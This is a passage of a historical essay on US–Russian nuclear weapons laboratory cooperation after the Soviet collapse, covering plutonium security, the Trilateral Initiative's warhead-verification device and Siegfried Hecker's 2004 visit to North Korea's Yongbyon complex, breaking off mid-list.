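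Rose Gottemoeller, later the State Department's senior arms control official, credits Neff with having the idea and persuading top people on both sides to back it (quoted in *Thomas L. Neff*, from Columbia University's AC4). That seems fair, but the deal also brought money to a Russian ministry that was struggling to pay its staff, and it did not require much trust. A buyer can measure the enrichment of a fuel delivery, though not determine whether the uranium came out of a warhead.

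One evening in Kiev, two of the unofficial visitors, Cochran and Paine, met the chairman of a Ukrainian parliamentary committee, and Cochran worked out on the back of an envelope what the uranium in the departing warheads was worth. Paine thinks he and Cochran may have been partly responsible for the delays that followed, as Ukraine held out for a share of that value. Ukraine eventually got a share, mainly in reactor fuel.

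### Hecker gets permission

On 16 December 1991, two days before the Kiev sessions began, Energy Secretary James Watkins held a retreat for his laboratory directors in Leesburg, Virginia. President Bush was worried that Soviet weapons scientists would go to work for countries such as Iran and Iraq. Cochran and Paine estimated that the scientists earned less than $10 a month at the exchange rate of the time. Watkins asked what could be done to keep them at home. Hecker said that he would have plenty of ideas if he ran one of their institutes and suggested going to ask them, and Watkins told him to do it.

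Hecker probably got permission more because the Soviet collapse had frightened Washington than because he was persuasive. He had already been making much the same case for a year or more when, according to Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate*, he finally convinced Watkins.

The Russian directors visited first, in February 1992. The Energy Department did not allow their hosts to say publicly who the visitors were. Denny Erickson, who organised the Los Alamos visit, says in Lab-to-Lab's *Dennis Erickson Interview* that he was terrified at the welcome dinner because the editor of the local newspaper was sitting behind him. The meetings at Livermore, the first stop, had been stiff. At each break, Livermore's senior people took the lift to the director's office to decide how to handle the next session, while three observers from Los Alamos stood outside with the Russians in a cloud of smoke.

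Later that month Hecker and John Nuckolls, the director of Livermore, flew to Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. On the first morning a guard confined Hecker to running along the edge of a football pitch. Hecker complained to Vladimir Belugin, the director of Arzamas-16, and after that he could run through the town.

Hecker had less luck with plutonium. At Arzamas-16, his hosts said they did their plutonium work elsewhere. His hosts at Chelyabinsk-70 showed him their plutonium laboratory, upstairs from the tritium laboratory. When Hecker asked how, in an emergency, they would find out within a couple of hours whether all their plutonium was still there, he got "stony silence".

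The Russians said that joint projects with Los Alamos would give them credibility with their own government, and made it clear that they did not want charity. Hecker also tried to interest them in the International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, Europe and Japan were setting up to pay weapons scientists for civilian work. Belugin thought it nearly worthless. He and his colleagues were willing to share sensitive matters with the Americans, but not with a broader international group. They trusted their old enemies more, perhaps because both sides did the same job and had the same kind of secrets to protect.

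The four laboratories drafted an agreement on the spot, listing topics from basic physics to the control of nuclear materials and the safety of weapons. Watkins approved the physics almost immediately but said that everything else had to go through the same interagency process as Nunn–Lugar projects. Physics came first because of this decision in Washington, not because the laboratories had planned it as a first step, since their list had included materials control from the beginning. Participants often describe the physics as the foundation of trust for the rest of the work, and there is a good deal of truth in this.

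### Magnets first

The main joint project was on extremely strong magnetic fields. The experimenters set up a field inside a metal tube and then crush the tube inwards with explosives. The field has no time to leak out through the metal, so it ends up squeezed into a much smaller space. Its strength multiplied by the area it fills stays roughly constant:

field before × area before ≈ field after × area after

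Shrinking the tube to a tenth of its diameter makes the field about 100 times stronger. In 1960, Max Fowler's group at Los Alamos reported fields of 10 to 15 million gauss, at least 20 million times as strong as the Earth's. Bomb designers also need to know how to crush metal evenly with explosives, so the leading experts in both countries worked at weapons laboratories.

Fowler had known of Alexander Pavlovskii of Arzamas-16 since 1965, when Soviet authorities barred him from a conference to which he had submitted papers. They met in 1982. At about that time the US Air Force asked Los Alamos to copy one of Pavlovskii's generators, which cost nearly $300,000. Pavlovskii came to a talk about the device and asked such awkward questions that Fowler stood up and admitted it was a copy. Pavlovskii later asked why Los Alamos had not ordered one from him. The two became good friends even though,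 as Fowler put it, "each of us was trying to get information from the other".

In October 1992, Los Alamos agreed to pay $100,000 for five of Pavlovskii's generators and another $100,000 to test a much larger one, designed by Vladimir Chernyshev, at Arzamas-16. The Energy Department did not want money meant for American nuclear weapons going to Russia, so the laboratory used its own research funds. Steve Younger, who led the project, decided with Shaner to pay only when the Russians delivered the work, which protected them from the charge that advance payments had gone missing. They did not track in detail how the institute then spent the money.

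Pavlovskii died in February 1993, and Younger feared the collaboration might suffer. A few weeks later he sat next to Yuri Trutnev, Khariton's deputy, at a banquet in Arzamas-16. Trutnev suspected the Americans of wanting to buy Russian technology and then leave. They talked so intensely that neither ate anything, and they ended the evening as friends. The work continued, and it no longer depended on one friendship, because by then the two laboratories had contracts and the Russian one badly needed the money.

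The cooperation depended on the money arriving. In August 1993 Belugin took Younger aside and told him that his staff were not getting regular salaries and that America had made many promises but delivered nothing. Younger reported this to Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, who told the Senate that the United States was driving the Russians into the hands of the Chinese. Congress voted $35 million for a programme to find the scientists civilian work with industry.

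On that visit Younger's team saw Chernyshev's generator, a column three metres tall, in one of the most secure areas of Arzamas-16. Large Russian technicians surrounded the visitors and bumped into anyone who strayed too far from the generator. The two teams fired it successfully in September. That autumn eight Russians went to Los Alamos, where the scientists measured the magnetic field at which a high-temperature superconductor stops conducting without resistance. The two laboratories later produced more than 400 papers together, according to *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (Roth, 2016).

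Most of this history comes from the participants, whose memories are fond but not always reliable. For example, Erickson describes Pavlovskii as a prominent presence at a 1989 conference in Novosibirsk, but Los Alamos Science prints a letter in which Pavlovskii apologised to Fowler for missing the conference because of his health.

### Keeping track of the plutonium

The laboratories could now return to the subject that had met with silence in 1992, the protection, control and accounting of nuclear material. Protection means keeping thieves away from the material. Control and accounting mean restricting who can handle it and keeping records that would show if any were missing. The Soviet Union had relied on guards and fences. An Arzamas-16 designer told Shaner that the Americans were lucky because they had always had open borders and a poorly disciplined military, and so had designed controls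 into their system. Russia had lost its closed borders and its discipline, and it had no such controls.

Ron Augustson, a materials specialist at Los Alamos, gradually learned that nobody checked the Russian institutes' huge system of paper records. The records were also useless for drawing up an inventory. When a plant made more plutonium than it needed, the staff put the surplus aside in case they ran short, and eventually forgot where it was.

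Augustson and his colleague Mark Mullen first worked on the problem through the official Nunn–Lugar programme. In August 1992 they began planning an accounting system for Mikhailov's storage building with Radi Il'kaev and two other scientists from Arzamas-16. The Pentagon wanted all the money spent in the United States, so none was available to pay Russian builders or buy Russian equipment. The Russians would not admit that theft by their own staff was an important risk. The effort stopped in December 1993.

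In April 1994 Hecker went to see Charles Curtis, the new under secretary of energy. The day before, members of Congress had criticised Curtis at a hearing, which Cochran had helped bring about, on reported thefts of Soviet nuclear material. Hecker proposed that the laboratories do the work directly and asked for about $2 million, which Curtis agreed to find.

Younger then telephoned Il'kaev to ask whether such a programme was possible. After a weekend of calls to Moscow, Il'kaev said it was. Mullen, Augustson and their Russian colleagues wrote a plan in both languages for a demonstration at Arzamas-16, and in June Hecker and Belugin signed the first six contracts. Younger remembers Belugin pausing, pen in hand, and looking at Hecker as if wondering whether he could believe him.

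During that visit Hecker asked Belugin how he knew that nobody was leaving with plutonium in a lunchbox. Belugin said it could not happen, then said a thief would face grave consequences. Hecker kept asking, and Belugin finally said, "It's a problem."

Construction began within two months. Half of the equipment was Russian and half American, and all of it fed into central computers. If someone made an unauthorised change in the area for assembling and taking apart weapons components, an alarm appeared on the operators' screens and went out across the system. The demonstration was running by January 1995 and was meant to win over officials from other Russian nuclear sites.

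The Americans could see all of this for themselves, because they had helped to plan it. They had less access to the sites where the Russians kept real weapons material. Russian staff installed the equipment there, sometimes without letting the Americans in, and planned to use Russian-made devices at the most sensitive points.

Working directly was faster. The laboratories had a system running nine months after Curtis agreed, while sixteen months of official talks had produced no building. But a demonstration is a much smaller job than a storage building, and the same people had already spent nearly two years discussing designs at meetings that the official programme paid for. Joseph Pilat, a Los Alamos arms control specialist, blamed the Russian bureaucracy for the delays at least as much as the American one. The official programme also did work that no laboratory could have done. By 1996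 it had spent over $1 billion, mostly on destroying missiles and their silos, and had helped move warheads from the other former Soviet republics back to Russia.

The Energy Department took over the official materials programme from the Pentagon in fiscal year 1996 and began to run it more like the laboratories' own programme. By then the laboratories were working with eight institutes of the Russian atomic ministry and with civilian sites such as Moscow's Kurchatov Institute. When the Americans visited Kurchatov in 1994, they found a reactor with a lot of highly enriched uranium and a guard without a rifle.

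Augustson gave that year's budgets as $5 million for the laboratories, $10 million for work with the Russian nuclear regulator and $30 million for the official programme at civilian institutes. A chronology in the same publication lists $45 million for the laboratories. Either that is the total of all three budgets or one of the figures is a misprint. Spending and the number of institutes are poor measures of success. Russia had more than a million kilograms of weapons-usable material, according to Hecker's *Nuclear cooperation essential*, and the 1996 account does not give the amount that the new equipment protected.

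### Access, money and secrets

Critics in Washington said Congress should end the programme as a failure if the Russians would not let Americans install the equipment. Shaner replied that watching a site director grow more enthusiastic as the systems went in gave him a "warmer feeling" than never talking to the director would have. This is weak evidence, because an enthusiastic director may still leave the alarms off.

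Hecker argued that the world would be safer if the Russians knew where their nuclear material was, whatever they did later. Russia had its own reasons to make the equipment work, because it would suffer too if someone stole its plutonium. The programme therefore differed from ordinary verification, in which the host may have something to hide from the inspectors, and the Americans had to trust Russian competence and persistence more than Russian honesty.

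The limits on access were strictest at the navy's warhead storage sites, which joined the programme later. Russian officials at first admitted only a few Americans. Roth reports that they also insisted on secrecy, and that Byron Gardner, who led the American team, told colleagues outside the programme nothing, even in Washington and at the laboratories. Admiral Vladimir Kuroyedov, who commanded the Russian navy, took a considerable risk by letting the Americans in, and probably would not have done so without the secrecy. But the secrecy also kept other American specialists from judging whether the work was any good.

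The fear of subsidising Russian weapons work had some basis. Pilat acknowledged that many Americans saw no advantage in healthy Russian weapons laboratories, and the Russian scientists had said openly that they hoped working with Los Alamos would help them get funding at home. The direct payments for physics were small, about $550,000 in 1996, but the international science centre that Belugin had dismissed was a bigger source. By Shaner's estimate, the two Russian warhead laboratories had a quarter to a third of its roughly $84 million, or $21 million to $28 million. Shaner argued that as long as Russia had nuclear weapons, it would be foolish to get rid of the people who knew how to look after them. That is a good argument for paying them, but it is not evidence that the money kept anyone from designing weapons.

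Both sides also worried about spying. Some Americans thought the laboratories might give away secrets, or that the money would end up with the Communist Party. Younger crossed out large parts of an 11-page list of topics from Pavlovskii as too sensitive or classified. According to Pilat, a significant minority in Russia regarded the whole collaboration as treason. Their suspicion had some basis. Hecker says his own staff had pressed him to use the chance to learn about the Soviet programmes, and Hugh Casey, who ran the industrial projects at Los Alamos, defended them in 1996 by pointing out that technical information was flowing mainly into the United States.

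### The disasters that did not happen

Looking back after nearly 25 years, Hecker writes in *Epilogue* that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true. There was no serious accident, no nuclear weapon was stolen, very little material went missing, and few scientists took their knowledge abroad. He calls the cooperation between the laboratories a critical contribution. Roth thinks the risk of nuclear terrorism would probably be significantly higher without it.

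It is hard to know how much of this the laboratories achieved. In a 2016 article, Hecker himself gives much of the credit to the dedication and patriotism of the Russian staff, and says the American programmes also helped. In 1996 he said he had always thought the danger of losing the scientists to Iraq or Iran was small. Pilat thought people had exaggerated both the brain drain and the risk of theft. If they were right, most of the scientists would have stayed at home anyway.

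The case for the materials work is stronger, because Augustson and Hecker had found specific weaknesses, such as unchecked records and unarmed guards, and the programme addressed them. But those weaknesses also make it hard to confirm that little material went missing. An institute that did not know how much plutonium it had in 1993 could not later prove that none had been stolen before the new system arrived.

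## Checking warheads without revealing their design, and the end of laboratory cooperation

The alarms and computers at Arzamas-16 helped the Russians keep track of their own plutonium. By the mid-1990s both governments also wanted to show other countries that plutonium from dismantled warheads would never go back into weapons. An inspector would have to confirm that a sealed container held such plutonium without learning anything about the weapon it came from, and the measurement aboard the *Slava* had shown that this could be difficult.

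The host therefore fears that the measuring device will leak secrets. The inspecting side fears that someone has rigged it, because the device stands in the host's building and the host will not let outsiders see the raw data. Certification assures the host that the device leaks no secrets, and authentication assures the inspecting side that its results are correct. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) write in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that either is fairly easy alone. Doing both is harder because each side wants to be the last to handle the device before it measures anything.

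The host demands total confidence, while the inspecting side gets only "appropriate" confidence. MacArthur and his co-authors, who worked at Los Alamos, thought this less unfair than it looks, because either side can veto the design and because the host will later be the inspector. The second argument does not apply to an international agency, which has no warheads to inspect.

### The Trilateral Initiative

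The most serious attempt to solve the problem involved such an agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) recounts how the IAEA joined the United States and Russia in 1996 in the Trilateral Initiative, a study that Russia had proposed. The aim was to put surplus weapons material under permanent IAEA monitoring. The United States had already placed 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under IAEA safeguards in 1993, but it could withdraw them at any time.

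Ordinary IAEA inspections would have revealed too much. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed members from helping other countries get the bomb, so neither government could legally let the agency's inspectors learn weapon secrets.

Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants considered four levels of ambition. The easiest was to accept only material that was no longer secret, and the hardest was to follow warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. They chose the second-easiest, which was to accept plutonium in secret shapes without trying to prove that it came from a warhead. This made the problem manageable, but a successful inspection would not show that anyone had dismantled a weapon, because any heavy enough piece of the right plutonium would pass.

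They also had to decide how many containers to measure. Their working rule, which they never formally adopted, was that losing about 1 percent of the monitored stock could matter strategically. If 1 percent of the containers in a very large store were fakes, inspectors would have to measure about 300 at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake.

### From the detector to the green light

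The participants first looked for a detector that could not pick up secrets at all, and found none. They decided instead to let a good detector measure everything and to surround it with an information barrier, equipment that shows the inspector only an agreed yes or no. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the design that American, Russian and IAEA specialists had worked out since December 1997. It answered three questions:

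- Is there plutonium in the container?
- Is it weapons-grade, with less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239?
- Does it weigh more than an agreed amount?

A germanium detector, the same kind as on the *Slava*, checks the first two by measuring the energies of the gamma rays. Checking the weight also requires a neutron counter. When a nucleus of plutonium-240 splits on its own, it often releases several neutrons at once, so the counter records how often neutrons arrive in groups. From this a computer can work out the mass of plutonium-240, then divide it by the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, measured from the gamma rays, to get the mass of plutonium-239. For example, 120 grams of plutonium-240 at a ratio of 0.06 means 2,000 grams of plutonium-239, or 2.12 kilograms in all, ignoring small amounts of other isotopes. If the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms, all three lights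 turn green.

The computer has to hold the true mass and ratio briefly, and both are secret, so the designers gave it memory that goes blank when the power fails, no hard drive, and software on chips that nobody can rewrite. Metal shielding stops radio signals from getting in or out. The operator can only press a few simple buttons, and the result leaves through a one-way link that carries only yes or no. If anyone opens a door during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power, which erases the data.

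The most useful feature for inspectors is an open mode, in which the device measures plutonium that is not secret and displays the full data so that they can check the arithmetic. In secure mode they see only the lights. This check is worthless if the measuring computer can behave differently in the two modes, so the designers kept the security switches separate from the measuring equipment, and the computer gets no signal about which mode is on.

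American specialists showed a first prototype at a Trilateral workshop in Los Alamos in June 1999. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* records that on 16 August 2000 they measured the plutonium core of a real American weapon in front of a Russian delegation. That version tested six properties, including the plutonium's age and whether its shape was symmetrical. The Americans first measured two ordinary plutonium samples with the data visible, then the weapon's core with only the lights visible. Afterwards the Russians picked one of the samples to be measured again in secure mode, to check whether the lights agreed with the data they had seen.

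Both prototypes sometimes failed in secure mode but worked perfectly in open mode, when the engineers could see what was going on. Secure mode hid all diagnostic messages, so the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes. This would help with repairs, but it would also give the inspectors another channel to worry about.

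Inspectors also need plutonium of known composition to test the device. The best test pieces would be weapon parts from the store, but inspectors are not allowed to measure those openly. They have to use unclassified pieces that may be quite unlike the weapon parts, and assume that a device that works on these pieces will also work on the weapon parts.

### Ten copies and a draw

In the Los Alamos proposal for satisfying both sides, engineers from the two countries first design the device together and allow no part that either side does not fully understand. The host then examines several identical copies and certifies them all. The inspecting side picks one copy at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home. The two sides test the chosen device together before they use it.

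Random selection avoids the dispute over who handles the device last. The host will not let inspectors open a device once it has measured a secret object. But inspectors can take an identical copy apart in their own laboratory for as long as they like, and the host cannot know in advance which copy they will choose.

Suppose the host supplies ten copies and has doctored three of them. The inspecting side draws four to dismantle. It can draw four copies from ten in 210 ways, and 35 of those include only honest copies. The chance of missing all three doctored devices is therefore

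7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 = 35/210 = 1/6

The host would get caught five times out of six. Even if it escaped detection, it might gain nothing, because three of the six remaining copies are undoctored and the inspectors might use one of those. The fraud works only one time in twelve. The host's best plan would be to doctor two copies, which raises its chance of success to one in nine but still leaves a two-in-three chance of exposure. A government that cares about its reputation would probably find those odds unattractive.

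These figures assume that the inspectors would recognise a doctored device when they took it apart, and that nobody changes anything after the draw, which may be harder to ensure. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that people often treat random selection as a cure-all, when it swaps one problem for another. The inspectors gain time and privacy for their examination, but now have to be sure that a large machine deep inside the host's country has stayed unaltered. The Los Alamos team suggested building the device from small modules, such as six separate slabs for a neutron counter, so that inspectors could draw parts of it and carry them home. If the modules are too small, though, they are easy to lose track of.

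### Wave at the camera

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, but Russian and American laboratories kept working on its device, the AVNG. *Reference material manufacture and certification for the AVNG* reports that Sarov, formerly Arzamas-16, built one under a contract with Los Alamos. *Testing the AVNG* gives the device's threshold as 2 kilograms of plutonium. The Russians demonstrated it over three days in June 2009.

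The American observers never entered the secure area that held the device and the plutonium. They sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, with a telephone, and watched video of the morning's measurements in the afternoon, with Russian experts there to answer questions. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, explains how the observers satisfied themselves that the recording was genuine. Each morning they handed over something the Russians could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video. They telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera, and later saw them do it. They also chose which plutonium sample came next, and once asked for a calibration with an empty container to see whether the device would react correctly.

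These clever tests make it very unlikely that the Russians faked the video, but they provide much less evidence about the inside of the box. The Americans relied there on having followed the design for years, and on samples whose composition they knew from Russian measurements. The Russians had made the samples, measured them at another institute and sealed them in containers. American specialists had checked the analysis of the data, and someone checked the seals at Sarov. Thron and colleagues claimed only that many such measures together increase confidence. By 2012 MacArthur and his co-authors conceded that the project had explored joint development without fully achieving it.

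The engineers knew each other well by then. In the early years they met twice a year, spoke by telephone every month and wrote to each other freely. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, thought that adversaries could not design such a device together without "some sort of trust", although this might mean only that both wanted to finish it. Luke, who worked at Livermore, also assumed, without contradiction, that the inspecting side would not trust the host's measurements. Because the engineers knew each other, they could ask what a component was for and get a useful answer, which saved a great deal of time.

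Trust between the scientists could not replace the device, partly because the engineers had no authority to share secrets. Bukharin observes in *Russian and US technology development* that technical solutions became more important in the late 1990s, when it became clear that the two countries would not exchange classified information. Even an honest designer cannot promise that nobody will tamper with the device after it leaves the workshop. People also leave, and so many did during this project that it fell behind schedule, though Luke blamed budgets and policymakers as well.

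### Why nobody used it

By 2002 the three parties had a model agreement that was complete except for some details. They had also picked the first two sites, the K-Area storage facility at Savannah River in South Carolina and the plutonium store at Mayak in the Urals, for which Mikhailov had sought American money. Their officials and experts had held 98 joint events in six years, according to the conference abstract *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014). Then the American and Russian governments declared the study a success and left it to each country to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither country did.

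Shea attributed this mainly to the change of leaders. The Russian atomic energy minister and the head of the American nuclear security agency had met the IAEA's director in September 2000 to review progress, according to IAEA (2000). George W. Bush's administration then said it did not support a list of disarmament steps that included the initiative, and Vladimir Putin's government was less enthusiastic about it than its predecessor. A separate US–Russian agreement of 2000 on disposing of plutonium had also drawn attention away from the initiative. Because the initiative was only a feasibility study, the governments could drop it without breaking any promise.

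The working group's final report was too optimistic in saying that no technical problem stood in the way. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), reports that Shea himself named authentication as an unsolved problem at a 2014 seminar. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, the host would examine it by secret methods and might then reject it without saying why or even giving it back. The three parties had agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but had not yet done so.

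They also disagreed about when plutonium was safely beyond reuse. In the related disposal talks, Russian experts thought that mixing plutonium with radioactive waste was too easy to undo, while the Americans thought the radiation was a sufficient deterrent. Cost seems to have been a smaller obstacle. One unofficial estimate put verification at $10 million a year, far less than the United States was already spending in Russia.

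Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have settled all this with more time. Perhaps they could have, but the laboratories needed another seven years to demonstrate one device, and the IAEA would still have had to authenticate it.

No later treaty created a need for the device either. American and Russian arms treaties mainly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and visible, and dealt with warheads through counting rules. An inspector counting the warheads on a missile does not need to know how much plutonium they contain. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that no treaty had used any system of this kind as of April 2026.

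### How the cooperation ended

By 2009 the wider cooperation between the laboratories was already shrinking. Hecker traces the tension to the 1990s, when Washington saw the Russian nuclear complex as a source of danger and Moscow hoped it would help to rebuild the country's industry. As Russia recovered, it had less need of American money and less patience with American visitors. Its security services also became stricter about foreigners in the closed cities. Younger's team had got into a secure part of Arzamas-16 in 1993, whereas the observers of 2009 had to make do with a telephone and a video. (The comparison is slightly unfair, since the later visit involved plutonium.)

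The agreement behind the Nunn–Lugar programme expired in June 2013, and a narrower arrangement replaced it. That September the two governments signed a new agreement on nuclear and energy research, which might have revived cooperation between the laboratories. Five months later the crisis over Ukraine began, and Russia annexed Crimea. Both governments stopped authorising meetings between their weapons scientists and kept them away from each other's conferences. Hecker describes a stalemate in which each government regarded the work the other wanted as a favour. Washington was still willing to work on nuclear security but withheld approval for science and nuclear energy, while Moscow wanted the science and energy work but had lost interest in security work at its own sites.

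In the autumn of 2016 Russia suspended the research agreement and the plutonium disposal agreement, and an agreement on converting Russian research reactors ended. Mayhew (2021) wrote in *Back to the Future* that laboratory cooperation had "all but disappeared" by November 2021. Presidents Joe Biden and Putin had started talks on nuclear stability that summer, and Mayhew hoped the talks would revive cooperation between the laboratories.

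Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended the talks. That August, Russia closed its bases to inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries now have no agreed limits on their arsenals and no inspections, and their weapons laboratories no longer work together.

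### Old friends and new proposals

Some personal ties outlasted the official ones, but they could not get the scientists visas. Dozens of Russians and Americans contributed to Hecker's 2016 history of the cooperation, two years after their governments had stopped them from meeting. In its epilogue, Hecker wrote that a "reservoir of good will" remained and that recent agreements still provided a legal basis for working together. Within months, Moscow had suspended two agreements and a third had ended.

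In February 2022, the month of the invasion, American and Russian experts including Shea published *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (Cooley, Khlebnikov and colleagues, 2022), a joint paper on making IAEA inspections more efficient. It came out of an unofficial dialogue meant to revive the "Vienna spirit". The paper shows there was still some cooperation, but its subject was ordinary safeguards, and a retired official can write such a paper without access to a weapons laboratory. The people who have this goodwill are also getting older. Mayhew and colleagues worry about a growing gap between the generation that negotiated and built these systems and the one that may have to do it again.

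They want governments to restart direct work between the laboratories and to bring in countries without nuclear weapons where secrecy allows. A United Nations group of experts on verifying disarmament should begin work in 2027, which may give some specialists another place to meet. Mayhew had earlier suggested that the two national academies of sciences also cooperate, and that the laboratories study tamper-evident digital records and better satellite imagery.

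These proposals face a circular problem. Mayhew wrote in 2021 that cooperation builds trust but also requires a level of trust that no longer existed, so diplomats would first have to restore a minimum of it. The 1988 experiment is a reason to require less trust at the start, since the friendships formed only after the two governments had ordered the work. Mayhew and colleagues now argue that countries verify because they lack trust, and should stop using that lack as an excuse not to talk.

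The specialists also disagree about what the laboratories should do while no treaty is in sight. Mayhew wants technical work to continue whatever the political climate, because building a device takes longer than political interest lasts. Luke called research into "advanced information barriers" a waste of resources unless it served a particular agreement, because nobody can design a barrier without knowing which secrets it has to protect. The Sarov device partly supports both views. The engineers finished it years after politicians had lost interest, but they were able to because the Trilateral Initiative had already settled on three questions about plutonium. A mock agreement with equally precise terms would probably give the laboratories enough to work on, if their governments let them meet.

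## Scientists' visits to North Korea's Yongbyon site from 2004

Hecker had worked with Russian weapons scientists for more than a decade by late 2003, when John Lewis, a Stanford scholar of China and North Korea, invited him to look at North Korea's nuclear programme, which was much smaller and more secretive than Russia's. North Korean officials had indicated that they might let Lewis into their nuclear complex at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang, and he wanted someone with him who understood plutonium.

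*Visit to Yongbyon Nuclear Facilities in North Korea* (Hecker, 2004) traces the crisis to the 1994 Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA inspection in return for fuel oil and a promise of two modern power reactors. In October 2002 American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb, and thought they heard its officials admit it. The oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later said it had extracted the plutonium from 8,000 used fuel rods that the inspectors had been guarding. Outside specialists estimated the amount at 25 to 30 kilograms.

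Lewis's group reached Yongbyon on 8 January 2004. It included Hecker; Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy for talks with North Korea; and two Senate staff members, Keith Luse and Frank Jannuzi. The delegation was unofficial, but Hecker still worked at Los Alamos and needed the US government's permission to go, which he got. His reputation in Washington gave the group's report its value. In testimony recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *An Update on North Korean Nuclear Developments* (2004), Hecker said the North Koreans would never have let him in without the trust Lewis had built with them since 1987.

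### A host that wanted to look dangerous

Kim Gye Gwan, the vice foreign minister, told the visitors that "Hecker's presence will allow us to tell you everything," according to Hecker's written statement to the Senate, *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (2004). Kim wanted the group to take "an objective look" and said he would leave the conclusions to the Americans. Hecker thought the North Koreans were worried that Washington did not believe their claim about the plutonium, and wanted an independent witness. They were also promoting their December offer to freeze their nuclear activities again, and Kim said the visitors would see at Yongbyon how important a freeze would be.

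Kim worried about the opposite risk too. He asked more than once whether Washington might use Hecker's conclusions as a pretext for an attack.

North Korea wanted to look more threatening, which was unusual for a host. The Soviet officials who had opened the Krasnoyarsk radar and the laser site at Sary Shagan wanted to look less threatening than the Pentagon said they were, so their visitors had to worry about what the tour left out. Hecker also had to worry that North Korea was bluffing, for example by showing him an idle plant that had never processed the fuel rods, or a jar containing some metal other than plutonium.

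He brought no instruments, and both sides agreed that the visit was not an inspection. But he had handled a lot of plutonium in his career, and his hosts had the chief engineer of each building show him around. He told the senators that a chief engineer knows everything that goes on in the building, while a director has only an overview. His written statement used italics for what the North Koreans told him and ordinary type for what he saw himself.

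### The reactor and the empty pond

The engineers said they had restarted their small reactor in February 2003 and were now running it at full power, heating the town in place of the lost American oil. Hecker saw the control room and the reactor hall. In both the morning and the afternoon, he also saw the cooling tower giving off steam, which satellites had already detected. He concluded that the reactor was running, but said he could not tell how well it had run over the past year.

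A reactor of this type turns some of the uranium-238 in its fuel into plutonium, and this one made about 6 kilograms a year. When Hecker pointed this out, the engineers answered that they were making heat and electricity. They replied "of course" when he suggested that the plutonium was a by-product.

The group also drove twice past a larger reactor, which North Korea had stopped building in 1994, when it was supposedly within a year of completion. The finished reactor could have made about 56 kilograms of plutonium a year. Hecker saw cracked concrete, a badly rusted exhaust tower, no windows and no cranes. He concluded that North Korea could not produce plutonium much faster without a major construction project, which would be hard to hide. This may have been the most reassuring thing he learned that day. The reactor's poor condition was unlikely to be staged, because it made the programme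 look weaker than his hosts wanted. He did not see a third, even larger reactor 20 kilometres away, and would not vouch for its condition.

The most urgent question was what had happened to the fuel rods. In the 1990s an American team had helped to seal them in 400 steel canisters, 20 rods to each, and lower them into a deep pool of water. The IAEA had added seals and cameras. Hecker looked into the pool through a thin sheet of ice. The plates that had locked the canisters in place were gone, many canisters were missing, and others were open. His hosts said this showed that all the rods were gone. Hecker replied that he couldn't tell, because some canisters were still closed. After some thought, they offered to open any closed canister he chose. He picked one, the staff opened it under water, and it was empty.

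One canister is a very small sample. If a quarter of the closed canisters had still contained fuel, Hecker would have had a three in four chance of picking an empty one. But the hosts could not know which canister he would choose, so the offer would have been a real risk if they had been lying. The test and the missing canisters together convinced him that the rods had left the pond, except perhaps for a few broken pieces.

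He would not say where the rods had gone. They could have been in storage elsewhere. When he asked to see a dry storage building, his hosts said it had no workers that day and was not open for a tour. He thought storage unlikely because it would be dangerous. The rods' magnesium casing corrodes in water, and the engineers said about half of the American canisters had leaked.

### The reprocessing plant and the two jars

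The hosts said they had put all 8,000 rods through their reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid and separates the plutonium chemically. No American had been inside it before. The visitors walked along a third-floor corridor and looked through thick windows into the shielded rooms where the first steps take place. The engineers said they had started in mid-January 2003 and finished at the end of June, working round the clock and processing 375 kilograms of uranium a day. At that rate the 50 tonnes of fuel would have taken 133 days, less than the roughly 165 days they gave, so the claim was at least possible.

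Hecker found the plant in good repair and the answers to his questions technically sound. His hosts did not show him the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers purify the plutonium and turn it into metal. They said these were downstairs and not part of the tour. When they told him they had demonstrated that they had reprocessed the rods, he disagreed. He said they had shown him that they had the building, the equipment and the skill, but he could not tell whether the plant had run a week or six months earlier.

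The North Korean hosts asked, "Would you like to see the product?" and brought a red metal box into a conference room. Inside was a white wooden box with two glass jars. They said one jar contained 150 grams of plutonium oxalate, a powder that forms partway through the process, and the other contained 200 grams of plutonium metal, a small, funnel-shaped piece of scrap from a recent casting.

Without instruments, Hecker could make only crude checks:

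- **Appearance.** The powder was green, as plutonium oxalate is after some time in air. The metal was dark and rough, as if it had come from a mould, and had no loose oxide on it, so it had probably not been in the jar for many weeks.
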